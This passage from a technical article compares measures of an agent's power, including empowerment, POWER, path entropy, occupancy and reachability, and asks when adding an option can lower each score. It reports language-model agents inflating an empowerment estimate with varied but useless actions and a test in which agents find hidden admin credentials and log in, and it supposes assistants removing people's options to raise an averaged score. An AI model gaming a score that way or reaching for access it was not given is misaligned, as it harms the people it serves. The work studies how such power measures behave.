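Over long horizons, many action sequences become near-duplicates even when no option is added. In the second state of the three-state world, the agent has two choices, one of which leads into the trap. After five steps, 31 of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of reachable states falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, but it stays at 2 under the probabilities that maximize it. Jung and colleagues call this an important observation, and it is their reason for preferring capacity to mutual information at fixed probabilities, which is easier to compute.

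### Finding the maximum

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard method for computing capacity. It starts with equal probabilities and measures how much each action's results differ from the average over all actions. It then shifts probability toward the actions whose results differ most, and repeats until the information settles. In the example with the random third action, the first round changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the second changes them to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The information rises from 0.667 to 0.8, then 0.889, then 0.941, approaching 1. In the example with the duplicate action, one round is enough, and the two copies end up sharing half the probability.

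Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of action sequences, and that number grows exponentially with n. Researchers therefore often use an approximation, which can lose the guarantee. In deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues try a limited number of random action sequences and count the different states they lead to. This works well with enough samples, but with a fixed number of samples, the expected count is an average over random tries and can fall when options are added. Suppose every second move in the hub example has the same eight settings, so that the original building has 16 two-step sequences and the closet adds eight more, all ending in the closet. With 16 random tries, Salge and colleagues' formula gives 10.3 different final states on average before the addition and 8.9 afterward. The true number rises from 16 to 17, but the estimate falls because about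 a third of the tries now end in the closet.

### Empowerment as a radius

A result about capacity that Ji and colleagues apply to empowerment gives a second proof. Consider every distribution over later states that the agent can bring about from s, and call this set P(s). An observer must announce a single forecast, q, of where the agent will be. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)),

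measures in bits how badly the forecast fits if the true distribution is p, and it is zero only if the two match. Suppose the agent knows the forecast and picks whichever p fits it worst. Empowerment is the divergence the observer must still accept after choosing the best possible forecast:

E(s) = min over q of [ max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q) ]

The best forecast is the center of the reachable set, and empowerment is the set's radius. In the original hub, the best two-step forecast gives each final state a probability of 1/16. Its distance from any outcome in which one final state is certain is exactly 4 bits, so two-step empowerment is 4 bits.

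A pure addition can only add members to P(s), so for any forecast the observer might announce, the worst case is at least as bad as before. This includes the best forecast, so the radius cannot shrink.

Because the center is unique, a new action raises empowerment exactly when its outcome distribution is farther from the old center than the old radius. The old forecast for the hub assigned the closet zero probability, so the divergence of a certain arrival there from that forecast is infinite, and empowerment must rise. A duplicate action lies exactly on the boundary, and the chute's outcome distribution is 3 bits from the center, inside the radius of 4, so neither raises empowerment.

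Because of this condition, empowerment and POWER can respond differently to the same new option. Consider again the agent with poor aim, which has three outcomes to try for and an 80 per cent chance of success. Its empowerment is 0.663 bits. A new option gives it an even chance of the first or second outcome and no chance of the third. That lottery is 0.585 bits from the center, which is less than 0.663, so empowerment doesn't change. But an agent that wants anything except the third outcome can now succeed every time instead of 90 per cent of the time, and with independent uniform rewards its POWER rises. Empowerment satisfies the weak form of option inclusion, but it can stay the same when a new option helps with some goals.

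### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji and colleagues call the capacity *potential empowerment*, and the information that an agent's actual behavior produces *effective empowerment*. Philippe Capdepuy drew the same distinction in a 2011 thesis, but later work often blurs it. A hiker at the top of a mountain with trails on every side has high potential empowerment and can keep it by staying there. To produce effective empowerment, the hiker has to take different trails on different occasions.

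In Ji and colleagues' version, the agent draws a *skill*, a label that selects a policy, and follows that policy until a random stopping time. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and the state at that time when all labels are equally likely. Potential empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all assignments of policies to labels and all label probabilities.

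Giving every label the same probability can keep the information below capacity. Ji and colleagues describe an agent with a dial that gives at most a 50 per cent chance of reaching the first of two final states, when turned all the way up. Turned all the way down, it always leads to the second. If the agent has one skill for each end of the dial and uses them equally often, the result is 0.311 bits. Turning the dial up only 40 per cent of the time raises this to 0.322 bits, because the high setting is noisy and is better used less often.

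Even with equal label probabilities, adding options cannot lower the score if the number of labels stays fixed and the agent can choose the best policy for each label. Every old assignment of policies to labels is still available, so the maximum over assignments cannot fall. The score falls in the three-action example because every action gets its own label, even an unwanted one, and each new action adds another label.

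For a given way of behaving, effective empowerment never exceeds potential empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, for a person whose assistant can't see their goal. Capacity is the maximum over all possible inputs, and the person's actual behavior is one of those inputs, so it can't yield more. They also simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, in which the person always takes the best action for a randomly drawn goal. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, and the person's behavior produced an average of 0.497 bits.

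Adding an option can lower effective information even if the agent always chooses well and the upper limit on that information can't fall. In the earlier example, a person is equally likely to want quiet or light, and the left room is better for quiet while the right room is better for light. The room they enter carries 1 bit of information. If we add a sunroom worth 12 for either goal, when the best old rooms were worth 10 and 8, the person always goes to the sunroom and the effective information drops to zero. Yet the average value of the best room rises from 9 to 12, and one-step capacity rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term *aliasing* for different goals leading to the same behavior.

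### Estimates for language-model agents

Recent estimates for agents built on language models measure effective empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates, for each state an agent visits, the mutual information between the agent's next action and the state a random number of steps later. Its method, EELMA, trains neural networks to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action gives about the later state. The networks compare observations by meaning, so two differently worded descriptions of the same state don't count as two states.

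Song and colleagues tested the method on text versions of a small grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct calculations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They also computed the capacity for variants of both games. As they added movable boxes or discs, effective empowerment fell relative to capacity, and the agents' average reward also fell.

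A test that left the games unchanged separates the two kinds of measure most clearly. When Song and colleagues stopped telling the agents to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents had the same available moves, and therefore the same capacity, but made less use of those moves.

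Effective empowerment can still be a useful sign of ability. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, it rose with average reward in three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though some agents inflated their empowerment scores with varied but useless actions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and o3. In another test, the agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page and log in. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score comes from approximation error. The estimate was still higher when the agent gained access to more of the site, even though nobody had set up the method to look for logins.

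Effective empowerment has a serious gap as a test for gains in power, because it does not rise when an agent gains access and then behaves as before. It also would not rise for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the information in these tests comes from variation in the agent's actions. The researchers produced much of that variation by giving the agent many different tasks. A new tool could also lower the score. Language-model agents read a list of their tools, so a longer list may change how they use the old ones. The lower score would be evidence about the agent's behavior, but it would not mean that the agent could do less.

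Measuring potential empowerment would avoid these problems, but Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises it at scale in complex continuous worlds. Effective empowerment is a lower bound on potential empowerment when computed exactly. EELMA's estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it is the difference between two lower bounds.

### Odd horizons and lost journeys

Potential empowerment can give strange results even when researchers can compute it exactly. Turner and colleagues point out that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and that the score can keep changing depending on whether n is odd or even. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby with four side rooms and must return to the lobby right after entering any of them. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, so empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number it is always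 in the lobby, so empowerment is zero. With independent uniform rewards, the lobby's POWER instead approaches a single value, 0.65, because the agent spends half its time in the lobby and half in the side room with the highest reward.

A random stopping time like the one Ji and colleagues use also solves this problem. The agent is then in a side room a little less than half the time, and empowerment approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1.

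The other case in Turner and colleagues' comparison concerns control over the states an agent passes through on the way to a final state. In one building, the agent chooses between two rooms, each of which leads to its own final state. In a second building, each room leads to both final states, so the agent chooses again. At every horizon, the agent can reach exactly two places in each building, so empowerment is 1 bit in both. But an agent that likes the left room and the right final state can have both only in the second building. At γ = 0.5, with independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

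Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole paths instead of final states, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this. In a deterministic world, this counts the different paths an agent can follow, so the first building gets 1 bit and the second gets 2 bits. The inclusion proof still holds because the agent can assign zero probability to every path through the new door. However, the score then counts control over every detail along the way, including details that matter to no goal.

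### High empowerment that serves no goal

Under favorable assumptions, empowerment guarantees some ability to earn rewards. Ji and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states, where each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. With their scaling of the rewards, the average reward from an agent's best skill is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its skills and the states that follow. This is only a lower bound, so it does not guarantee that the state with more empowerment is better for earning rewards.

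The agent with poor aim shows that an agent with less empowerment can expect a higher reward. It has 0.663 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit. But if rewards are independent and uniform, the agent with poor aim can expect 0.675 from its best choice and the other only 0.667, because having a third outcome to aim for makes up for the misses. In Ji and colleagues' version, the agent hits its target 23 times in 30, and the reversal relies on rewards that vary more when there are more outcomes. When the agent hits its target 80 per cent of the time, as here, the reversal doesn't need that assumption.

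In continuous worlds, an agent can have high empowerment even when its choices barely affect its reward. Suppose an agent can place a pointer at any of a million positions within a millimeter. If an observer can distinguish all of them, the agent's empowerment is about 20 bits, five times that of the hub. But if the reward changes smoothly with position, every placement is worth almost the same. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable skills can fit in an arbitrarily small region, so empowerment can grow without limit while the difference in reward between the best and worst skill shrinks toward zero.

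A discrete world can have the same problem if rewards vary only in ways the agent can't affect. Suppose all 16 final states in the hub example share a single reward of uncertain size. The agent still has 4 bits of two-step empowerment, but no choice of exit does better than any other. Adding the closet with the same reward would raise empowerment to 4.09 bits and leave the agent as well off as before.

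## How a dead end lowers random-walk and path-entropy scores

POWER and empowerment both assume that the agent makes the best use of its options, so adding a bad door doesn't lower them. Other scores assume that the agent moves at random and is as likely to go through a bad door as a good one. In the hub example, a random agent enters the closet a third of the time, so adding the closet can lower the mean over its walks. It can also lower *path entropy*, the uncertainty about which path the agent will follow, but only if the old doors already led to a wide enough variety of paths.

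### Diluting a mean

Let m be the mean score over the old branches, b the score of a new branch, and w the probability that the walker takes the new one. If the old branches keep their proportions to one another, the new mean is

m′ = (1 − w) · m + w · b = m + w · (b − m)

The mean falls whenever the new branch scores below the old average, even if the branch is good. This is why adding the closet lowered the mean over rooms from 6 to 5 in the earlier example of quiet and light.

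In the hub example, suppose a walk scores 1 if it ends in one of the 16 final states and 0 if it ends in the closet. Every walk in the original building scores 1. With the closet, w is 1/3, so the mean score falls to 0.667. The corridor has the same effect because a walker that enters it never reaches a final state behind a room. The chance of reaching a particular final state, such as the third exit of the left room, falls from 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 to 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, even though an agent that wanted to reach that exit could do so with certainty in both buildings.

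Giving the closet any positive weight lowers the mean, but how far it falls depends on how the walker picks its path. If the walker chooses with equal probability among the 17 complete paths instead of the three doors, the closet's weight is only 1/17 and the mean falls to 0.941.

An assistant rewarded for raising such a score would remove useful options as well as useless ones. If three options are worth 10, 8 and 3, their mean is 7. Removing the 3 raises the mean to 9. Removing the 8 as well raises it to 10, the highest it can go, and leaves the person with only one option.

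### Random games

People use averages over random play partly because they are easy to compute. In Monte-Carlo evaluation, a game-playing program scores a position by playing on from it many times with random moves and averaging the results. Suppose a position has one winning move and nine losing ones. Its score under random play is 0.1, although a player who finds the winning move always wins. Adding ten more losing moves would halve the score, but that player would still win.

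Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes a backup operator, which is a rule for turning the scores of the available moves into a score for the position. The operator starts as a mean and, as the number of simulated games grows, moves gradually toward the min-max value, which assumes that each player makes the best move on every turn.

There is a good statistical reason not to take the maximum after only a few games. Suppose all ten moves win half the time, and the program tries each in four random games. The move that looks best will have won 86 per cent of its games on average, purely by luck. With so few games, the mean can be a safer estimate than the maximum of what good play would achieve. That doesn't make it a good definition, and a program that has played enough games no longer needs it.

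### Averaging and inclusion conflict in general

The trouble with means doesn't depend on the hub or on equal weights. Take any ranking of sets of options that places the union of two sets strictly between them whenever they share no options and one ranks above the other. Writing ≻ for "ranks above",

if A ≻ B, then A ≻ A ∪ B ≻ B.

Option inclusion requires A ∪ B to rank at least as high as A, because it contains every option in A. A ranking can meet both requirements only if it ties every pair of sets with no options in common. If there is always a third set, C, that shares no options with A or B, then A and B must tie even when they overlap, because each ties with C. In that case, only the trivial ranking, in which all sets tie, meets both requirements.

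Economists have studied rankings of this averaging kind, for a different purpose. Gravel, Marchant and Sen, in *Ranking Completely Uncertain Decisions by the Uniform Expected Utility Criterion*, treat all the possible results of a decision as equally likely and compare decisions by their expected utility. (This is Arunava Sen, not the Sen of the defective gearbox.) They generalise the criterion in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity* (2016), where each result x has a plausibility p(x), always above zero, as well as a utility u(x). The value of a set A is then

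v(A) = Σ p(x) · u(x) / Σ p(x), summing over the results x in A.

They derive this family of rankings from three axioms, one of which they call Averaging, together with a condition that the supply of possible results is rich enough. It is easy to check that the formula puts unions in between. Write P(A) for the total plausibility of the results in A. If A and B share no results,

v(A ∪ B) = [P(A) · v(A) + P(B) · v(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

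Both weights are positive, so the result lies strictly between v(A) and v(B) if those differ. Changing the plausibilities can shrink the fall but can't prevent it.

For the decisions that Gravel and colleagues have in mind, a ranking should fall when a bad enough outcome is added. In one of their examples, a regulator must judge a climate policy from several scientific estimates of how much the Earth will warm. If a credible new estimate predicts more warming than the rest, the policy should be judged worse, because the regulator can't choose which estimate will turn out to be true. They also compare a decision that yields either $1 or $1,000,000 with one that could yield any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. Rules based only on the best and worst results must favor the first, but Gravel and colleagues see a convincing case for the second. If utility is the square root of the money,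 the mean utilities are about 500 and 667.

A menu differs from these decisions because the agent chooses from it. Foster distinguishes this kind of menu from one where nature draws an option at random. An averaging score of power treats the agent's own options as if they were things that might happen to the agent.

### Diluting an entropy

The path entropy of the union doesn't always lie between those of its parts. Adding a dead end can raise path entropy because it adds uncertainty about whether the walker will take the new branch.

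Let H be the entropy of the walker's path before the addition and H_b the entropy of its path once it is inside the new branch. To identify a path in the new building, first say whether it uses the new branch, and then say which path it is within the new or the old part. The first piece of information has the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w:

h(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂ (1 − w)

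The second piece has entropy H_b with probability w and H otherwise, provided the old branches keep their proportions. The new path entropy is therefore

H′ = h(w) + (1 − w) · H + w · H_b

Subtracting H leaves h(w) − w · (H − H_b). The score gains h(w) from the new uncertainty and loses w · (H − H_b) because the walker spends less of its time on the varied old paths. It falls exactly when

H − H_b > h(w) / w

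In the original hub, the 16 paths are equally likely, so H is 4 bits. The closet has no further choices, so H_b is 0. With w = 1/3, h(w) is 0.918 and the threshold is 2.755 bits. H is above the threshold, so adding the closet lowers the score to 0.918 + 2.667 = 3.585 bits. This is the entropy of 12 equally likely paths, although the building now has 17. Each path in this building ends in a different state, so the information carried by uniformly random moves falls by the same amount.

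The same closet raises the score if the rooms have fewer exits. The last column below shows what would happen if we could choose w to maximize the entropy.

| Exits per room | Path entropy before | With closet, w = 1/3 | With closet, best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.252 | 2.322 |
| 3 | 2.585 | 2.642 | 2.807 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.918 | 3.170 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.585 | 4.087 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 8.252 | 11.001 |

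Adding a dead end raises the score when each room has two or three exits and lowers it when each has four or more. The drop grows with the number of exits. With 1,024 exits per room, the score falls from the equivalent of 2,048 equally likely paths to about 305.

A closet can lower the score even when the hub has many good rooms. Adding a closet to a hub with k equally good rooms lowers the score if each room has more than ((k + 1)/k)^(k + 1) exits. This threshold is 4 for one room and 3.375 for two, and it approaches 2.718 as the number of rooms grows. With many rooms, three exits per room are enough for this to happen.

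The closet can also raise path entropy over a short horizon and lower it over a longer one. Suppose each room has two exits, and each exit leads to a garden where the walker chooses between two directions at every step. Over two steps from the hub, adding the closet raises path entropy from 2 bits to 2.252. Over three steps, the closet lowers it from 3 bits to 2.918, because the third step adds one bit for a walker in a garden and none for a walker in the closet.

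In each row of the table, whether the score falls or rises depends only on w. For the original hub, any positive w below about 0.156 raises the score, and the best value is 1/17, which makes all 17 paths equally likely. Setting w to zero gives the old entropy, so the maximum over w can't be lower than that. A random walk at the hub fixes w at 1/3, which is above 0.156, so the score falls.

### Causal entropic forces

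The best-known use of path entropy comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggested that intelligent behavior might arise when a physical system is pushed toward states from which many different futures are open. They define the *causal path entropy* of a present state x(0) over a time τ as

S(x(0), τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

Here x(t) is a whole path, and the integral runs over all paths of duration τ that start at x(0). Boltzmann's constant k converts the result to physical units. Apart from k, S is ordinary path entropy for continuous movement. The force on the system points in the direction that increases S fastest, and the causal path temperature sets its strength.

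The path probabilities come from the system's dynamics and from noise. In the simulations, a heat bath gives the moving parts random kicks at short, regular intervals, and the system follows its ordinary mechanics between kicks. The equations that generate the future paths include friction, internal forces and the kicks, but not the causal entropic force itself. The force at each moment therefore depends on what would happen if nothing steered the system from then on. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the result as an average over short-term directions, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths each direction opens up.

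They applied the force to four simple systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the center, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it there. From the upright position, the cart needs little energy to swing the pole to any other angle.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer modeled this on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows.
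- Two discs in separate compartments, each under its own force, lined up and pulled both ends of a string together, which brought an object within reach.

These behaviors appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's internal energy and τ was long enough, for example longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

The results are striking for such a short formula, but they don't show that causal path entropy respects inclusion. All four systems do well by moving to a position with more varied futures in an unchanging world. None of the demonstrations compares a position's score before and after it gains an option. The formula also takes no maximum over the agent's later choices, so an added option can dilute the score. If noise carries a particle through each open door of the hub equally often, its path entropy falls from 4 bits to 3.585 when the closet opens.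 The force would therefore favor a copy of the building without the closet over one with it.

Avoiding a building with a dead-end closet makes sense for a particle moved by random noise, since it may well drift into the closet and stay there. A person who can walk past the closet does not have this reason to avoid the building.

Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that the causal entropic force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because only one path is then possible from each state. Empowerment does not need noise, and is 4 bits at the deterministic hub. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) reports a formal link between the two. Generalising empowerment and letting the agent act only at the first time step gives a controlled version of causal entropic forcing, in which the rest of the path follows from the system's dynamics.

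### What a flock can see

A more recent model of flocking, from Devereux and Turner's *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion* (2023), looks similar but has a different form. It simulates groups of discs that move on a plane and see one another. At each step, a disc can continue at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. Each disc works out the tree of its possible moves several steps ahead, and in the basic model it assumes the others will keep going straight. A ring of sensors registers which directions other discs block, so each point in the tree has a view made up of a pattern of black and white.

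For each possible first move, the disc pools the views at all the points that follow that move and computes the entropy of the pooled collection. It then makes the move with the highest entropy. Although no rule made them stay together or align, the discs formed cohesive groups that flew in the same direction, like birds. Other speeds and turning rates produced groups that rotated, more like fish or insects.

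This measure is the entropy over views, whereas causal path entropy is the entropy over whole paths. A disc that could reach the same ten views in a thousand orders would have high path entropy but only ten views. The measure also gets its probabilities by counting points in a tree of deliberate moves, without a heat bath. It takes a maximum only over the first move.

Taking the maximum only partly protects the score from dead ends. Adding a first move can't lower the highest entropy, because the old moves keep their scores, but adding a move later in the tree can. Suppose one branch has eight points with eight different views, which gives 3 bits. Adding eight points that all show the same blank view gives that view half the weight and lowers the entropy to 2.5 bits.

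### Maximising path entropy over policies

The protection is complete if the agent can choose well at every step. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to keep their future paths as varied as possible. Under this *maximum occupancy principle*, food and other rewards matter only because an agent that runs out of them can't keep moving. The value of a state is

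V*(s) = max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (α · H(A | sₜ) + β · H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The first entropy is the uncertainty about which action the policy π will take in state sₜ. The second is the uncertainty about the next state once the action is known. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so only the first entropy counts.

In a deterministic world with those weights, the best value satisfies a simple equation, here in bits:

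V*(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γ · V*(s′)), summing over the available actions, where s′ is the state each leads to.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues need γ below 1 for agents that go on choosing forever. An agent starting at the hub makes at most two choices, so we can set γ to 1. The value of a state is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of paths from it. A final state has one path and a value of 0, a room has eight paths and a value of 3 bits, and the hub has 16 paths and a value of 4 bits. Adding the closet gives the hub a 17th path and raises its value to 4.09 bits. Adding the corridor instead has the same effect, because an agent inside it has no choices to make. At γ = 0.9, adding either one raises the hub's value from 3.70 bits to 3.81.

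At the best value of w in the table above, the policy enters the closet with probability 1/17 and each room with probability 8/17. A random walker and an occupancy-maximising agent both move unpredictably, and they behave identically in open, uniform space. But the occupancy-maximising agent is more likely to choose a door with more variety behind it.

A pure addition cannot lower V*, because the agent can keep its old policy and give every new action probability zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove the same result by considering what happens when actions are removed, as a step in showing that their solution is optimal. They start with a value of zero in every state and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Forbidding some actions removes positive terms from the sums, so no value in any round is higher than it would have been with those actions allowed. The same is therefore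 true of the final values.

### Occupancy and empowerment compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested what difference the maximum makes in a simulated arena of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left died and could only stay put. Random walkers starved before they had seen much of the arena. Occupancy-maximising agents entered all four rooms, and they visited every location unless each meal gave little energy. When their energy ran low, they headed for food with almost no variation in their movements. A random walker can't make that adjustment, because its probabilities stay the same even when death is one step away.

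They also ran an agent that always moves to the neighboring state with the highest five-step empowerment. It went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. A similar agent controlling a cart with a pole kept the pole near upright, where small pushes have large effects. The occupancy-maximising agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles.

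Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found much the same when agents couldn't tell from a distance whether food was available. Their grid had two food sources in opposite corners. The occupancy-maximising agent traveled between them when its energy was above about half its maximum and went straight to food when it was lower. The empowered agent settled near one source. Its five-step horizon was too short to include the other, and a ten-step horizon would have needed much more computation.

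As expected, the agent built to maximise variety shows the most of it, but the comparison doesn't settle which score is the better measure of power. An agent can have many options and use few of them, like the hiker who stays at the top of the mountain. The occupancy score is easier to compute, because its value in each state follows from the values of the next states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that empowerment can't be computed this way, so they had to go through every possible sequence of actions for each state separately.

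### Duplicate doors and idle levers

The occupancy score meets the strict form of option inclusion, not just the weak form, even for duplicate actions. Every new action adds a positive term to the sum, so the value of the state where the agent gains it always rises. A second door to the left room doesn't let the agent go anywhere new and leaves empowerment unchanged, but it raises the hub from 16 paths to 24 and its occupancy value from 4 bits to 4.585. Adding the closet, which is a new place, raises the value by only 0.09 bits.

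Worse, actions count toward the score even if they do nothing. If the closet has two levers, neither connected to anything, and the agent can pull one or the other forever, the closet scores 10 bits at γ = 0.9, while the original hub scores 3.70. The best policy at the hub would enter the closet more than 97 per cent of the time.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this result by giving a dead agent only one action, "stay". The score depends heavily on how many actions the modeler gives each state. If all states share one list of actions, as in Turner and colleagues' convention, and β = 0, then the best policy is a random walk, and every state has the same occupancy score because the agent always picks from an equally long list. Kiefer makes the related argument that these agents' apparent will to survive depends on how the model divides the world into actions and states.

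Setting β above zero also rewards unpredictable results. With α and β both equal to 1, the chute that drops the agent into either room at random raises the hub's value from 4 bits to 5, more than a duplicate door does. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this effect in a version of the arena where one room moved agents at random, whatever they did. The higher β was, the more time agents spent in that room, though agents that looked far enough ahead stayed away because they couldn't rely on getting food.

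Subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions at each step removes the credit for duplicate doors, but also the credit for useful ones. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered this variant, which scores a policy by how closely it matches a uniformly random one. The best possible score is then zero in every state, including death. The agent reaches that score by moving at random, and in their simulation it died quickly.

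## When average reachability falls

Adding a dead end lowers a random walker's score because the walker sometimes enters it by chance. The score can also fall for an agent that always takes the best route, if the measure averages over a list of destinations and the new option makes that list longer.

### Reaching one target

*Reachability* is how surely and how soon an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the discounted reachability of a target y from a state x as

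R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. If the agent never arrives, γᴺ counts as zero. In a deterministic world, R is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route. At γ = 0.9, R is 0.729 for a target three steps away and 1 for the state the agent is already in.

When outcomes are uncertain, the best policy balances speed against risk. Suppose the agent can reach the roof in three steps by the stairs, or take a faulty lift that works half the time and uses one step per attempt. The lift scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.81 + … = 0.818, which is higher than the score for the stairs. As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that R approaches the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching the target. The stairs and the lift then both score 1.

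For a fixed target, R is the optimal value of a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so a pure addition can't lower R. Any fall in a measure must therefore come from how it combines the values of R for different targets.

### A near closet and a long corridor

At γ = 0.9, reachability from the hub is 1 for the hub itself, 0.9 for each of the two rooms, and 0.81 for each of the 16 final states. The sum is 1 + 1.8 + 12.96 = 15.76, and the mean over the 19 states is 0.829.

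The closet is one step away, so it adds 0.9 to the sum. The corridor adds 0.9 for its first cell, 0.81 for its second and so on down to 0.349 for its tenth, or 5.86 in all.

| Discounted reachability from the hub | Original | With closet | With corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 19 | 20 | 29 |
| Sum | 15.76 | 16.66 | 21.62 |
| Mean | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.746 |

The sum rises in both cases, and rises more for the corridor. The mean rises slightly for the closet, which is nearer than the average state, but falls for the corridor, whose cells average only 0.586. A corridor of one or two cells would raise the mean, but a longer one would lower it. With 100 cells, the mean would be 0.208.

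An assistant rewarded for raising the mean would brick up the corridor, and it would have reason to keep going because the original final states are also slightly below average. If demolished places drop off the list, removing all 16 raises the mean to 0.933. Removing the two rooms as well leaves the agent sealed in the hub, with no other places in the world, and raises the mean to 1, the highest possible score.

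The mean cannot fall if the new option only connects states already included in it. A direct door from the hub to one of the final states would raise that state's reachability from 0.81 to 0.9 and leave the other 18 unchanged, so the mean would rise to 0.834.

### Rooms that gain nothing

Dropping the discount removes the problem at the hub. An agent at the hub can reach all 19 states in the original building and all 29 with the corridor, so the fraction it can reach is 1 in both. More generally, if an agent can reach k of n states and m new reachable states are added, the fraction goes from k/n to (k + m)/(n + m), which is never smaller.

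This requires that the agent can reach every new state with certainty. If the builder instead adds a trapdoor that drops the agent into one of ten closets at random, the agent can reach each closet with a probability of only 1/10. Together the closets add 1 to the sum of reachabilities and 10 to the number of states, so mean undiscounted reachability at the hub falls from 1 to 20/29, or 0.690.

Even an ordinary corridor lowers the score elsewhere in the building. From the left room, the agent can reach the room itself and its eight final states, which is 9 of 19 states, or 0.474. Adding the corridor raises the total to 29 states, so the score falls to 9 of 29, or 0.310. The agent cannot return to the hub from the left room, so the new door there does not change which states it can reach.

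Sometimes people want to know a share. If a city opens ten new railway stations without lifts, the share of stations open to wheelchair users falls, and campaigners would be right to point this out. But wheelchair users have lost no options, since they can still reach every station they could reach before.

The share also depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states. If the modeler treated the whole corridor as a single state, one step from the hub, the model would be identical to the one with the closet, and the mean would rise to 0.833 instead of falling to 0.746.

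### Goals drawn from a growing list

POWER has the same weakness if its goals come from a list of states. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. At γ = 1, only the state where the agent ends up matters, so POWER at the hub is 16/19, or 0.842. Adding the closet raises it to 17/20, or 0.850. Adding the corridor instead lowers it to 17/29, or 0.586, because nine of the ten new goals are cells where the agent can't stay.

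POWER rose in both cases with Turner and colleagues' independent rewards for every state. Here, by contrast, opening the corridor lowers each old state's chance of being the goal from 1/19 to 1/29.

A published score uses just such a list. Krakovna's follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), gives an agent a bonus for staying able to do whatever task it might get next. The next task is to reach one state, drawn uniformly from all states, and it pays 1 on arrival. Its optimal value is therefore the discounted reachability of that state. As *Be Considerate* (2021) writes out the formula, the bonus in a state that doesn't end the current task is

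β(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · V*ᵢ

where β sets the size of the bonus, F(i) is the probability of task i, and V*ᵢ is its optimal value. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bonus at the hub is 0.0829 in the original building and 0.0746 with the corridor.

This does little harm while the agent stays in one world, since dividing every state's sum by the same number doesn't change how the states rank. But it matters if someone compares the bonus before and after building work, or if the agent weighs the bonus against a task reward that stays the same size.

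To guarantee that the score can't fall, the weights on the old goals must not depend on the new option. One way is to keep a weight of 1/19 on each old state and give the new states zero weight, which leaves the hub's mean reachability at 0.829 when the corridor opens. Another is to include all 29 states from the start and count the unbuilt cells as unreachable. The mean then rises from 0.543 to 0.746 when the corridor opens, but this requires knowing in advance what the builder might add. The simplest remedy is to use the sum instead of the mean.

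An older reward for avoiding irreversible actions corresponds to a list with only one task, returning to the starting state. This list never grows, but the score ignores whether the agent can reach any other state.

### Comparing two states in one world

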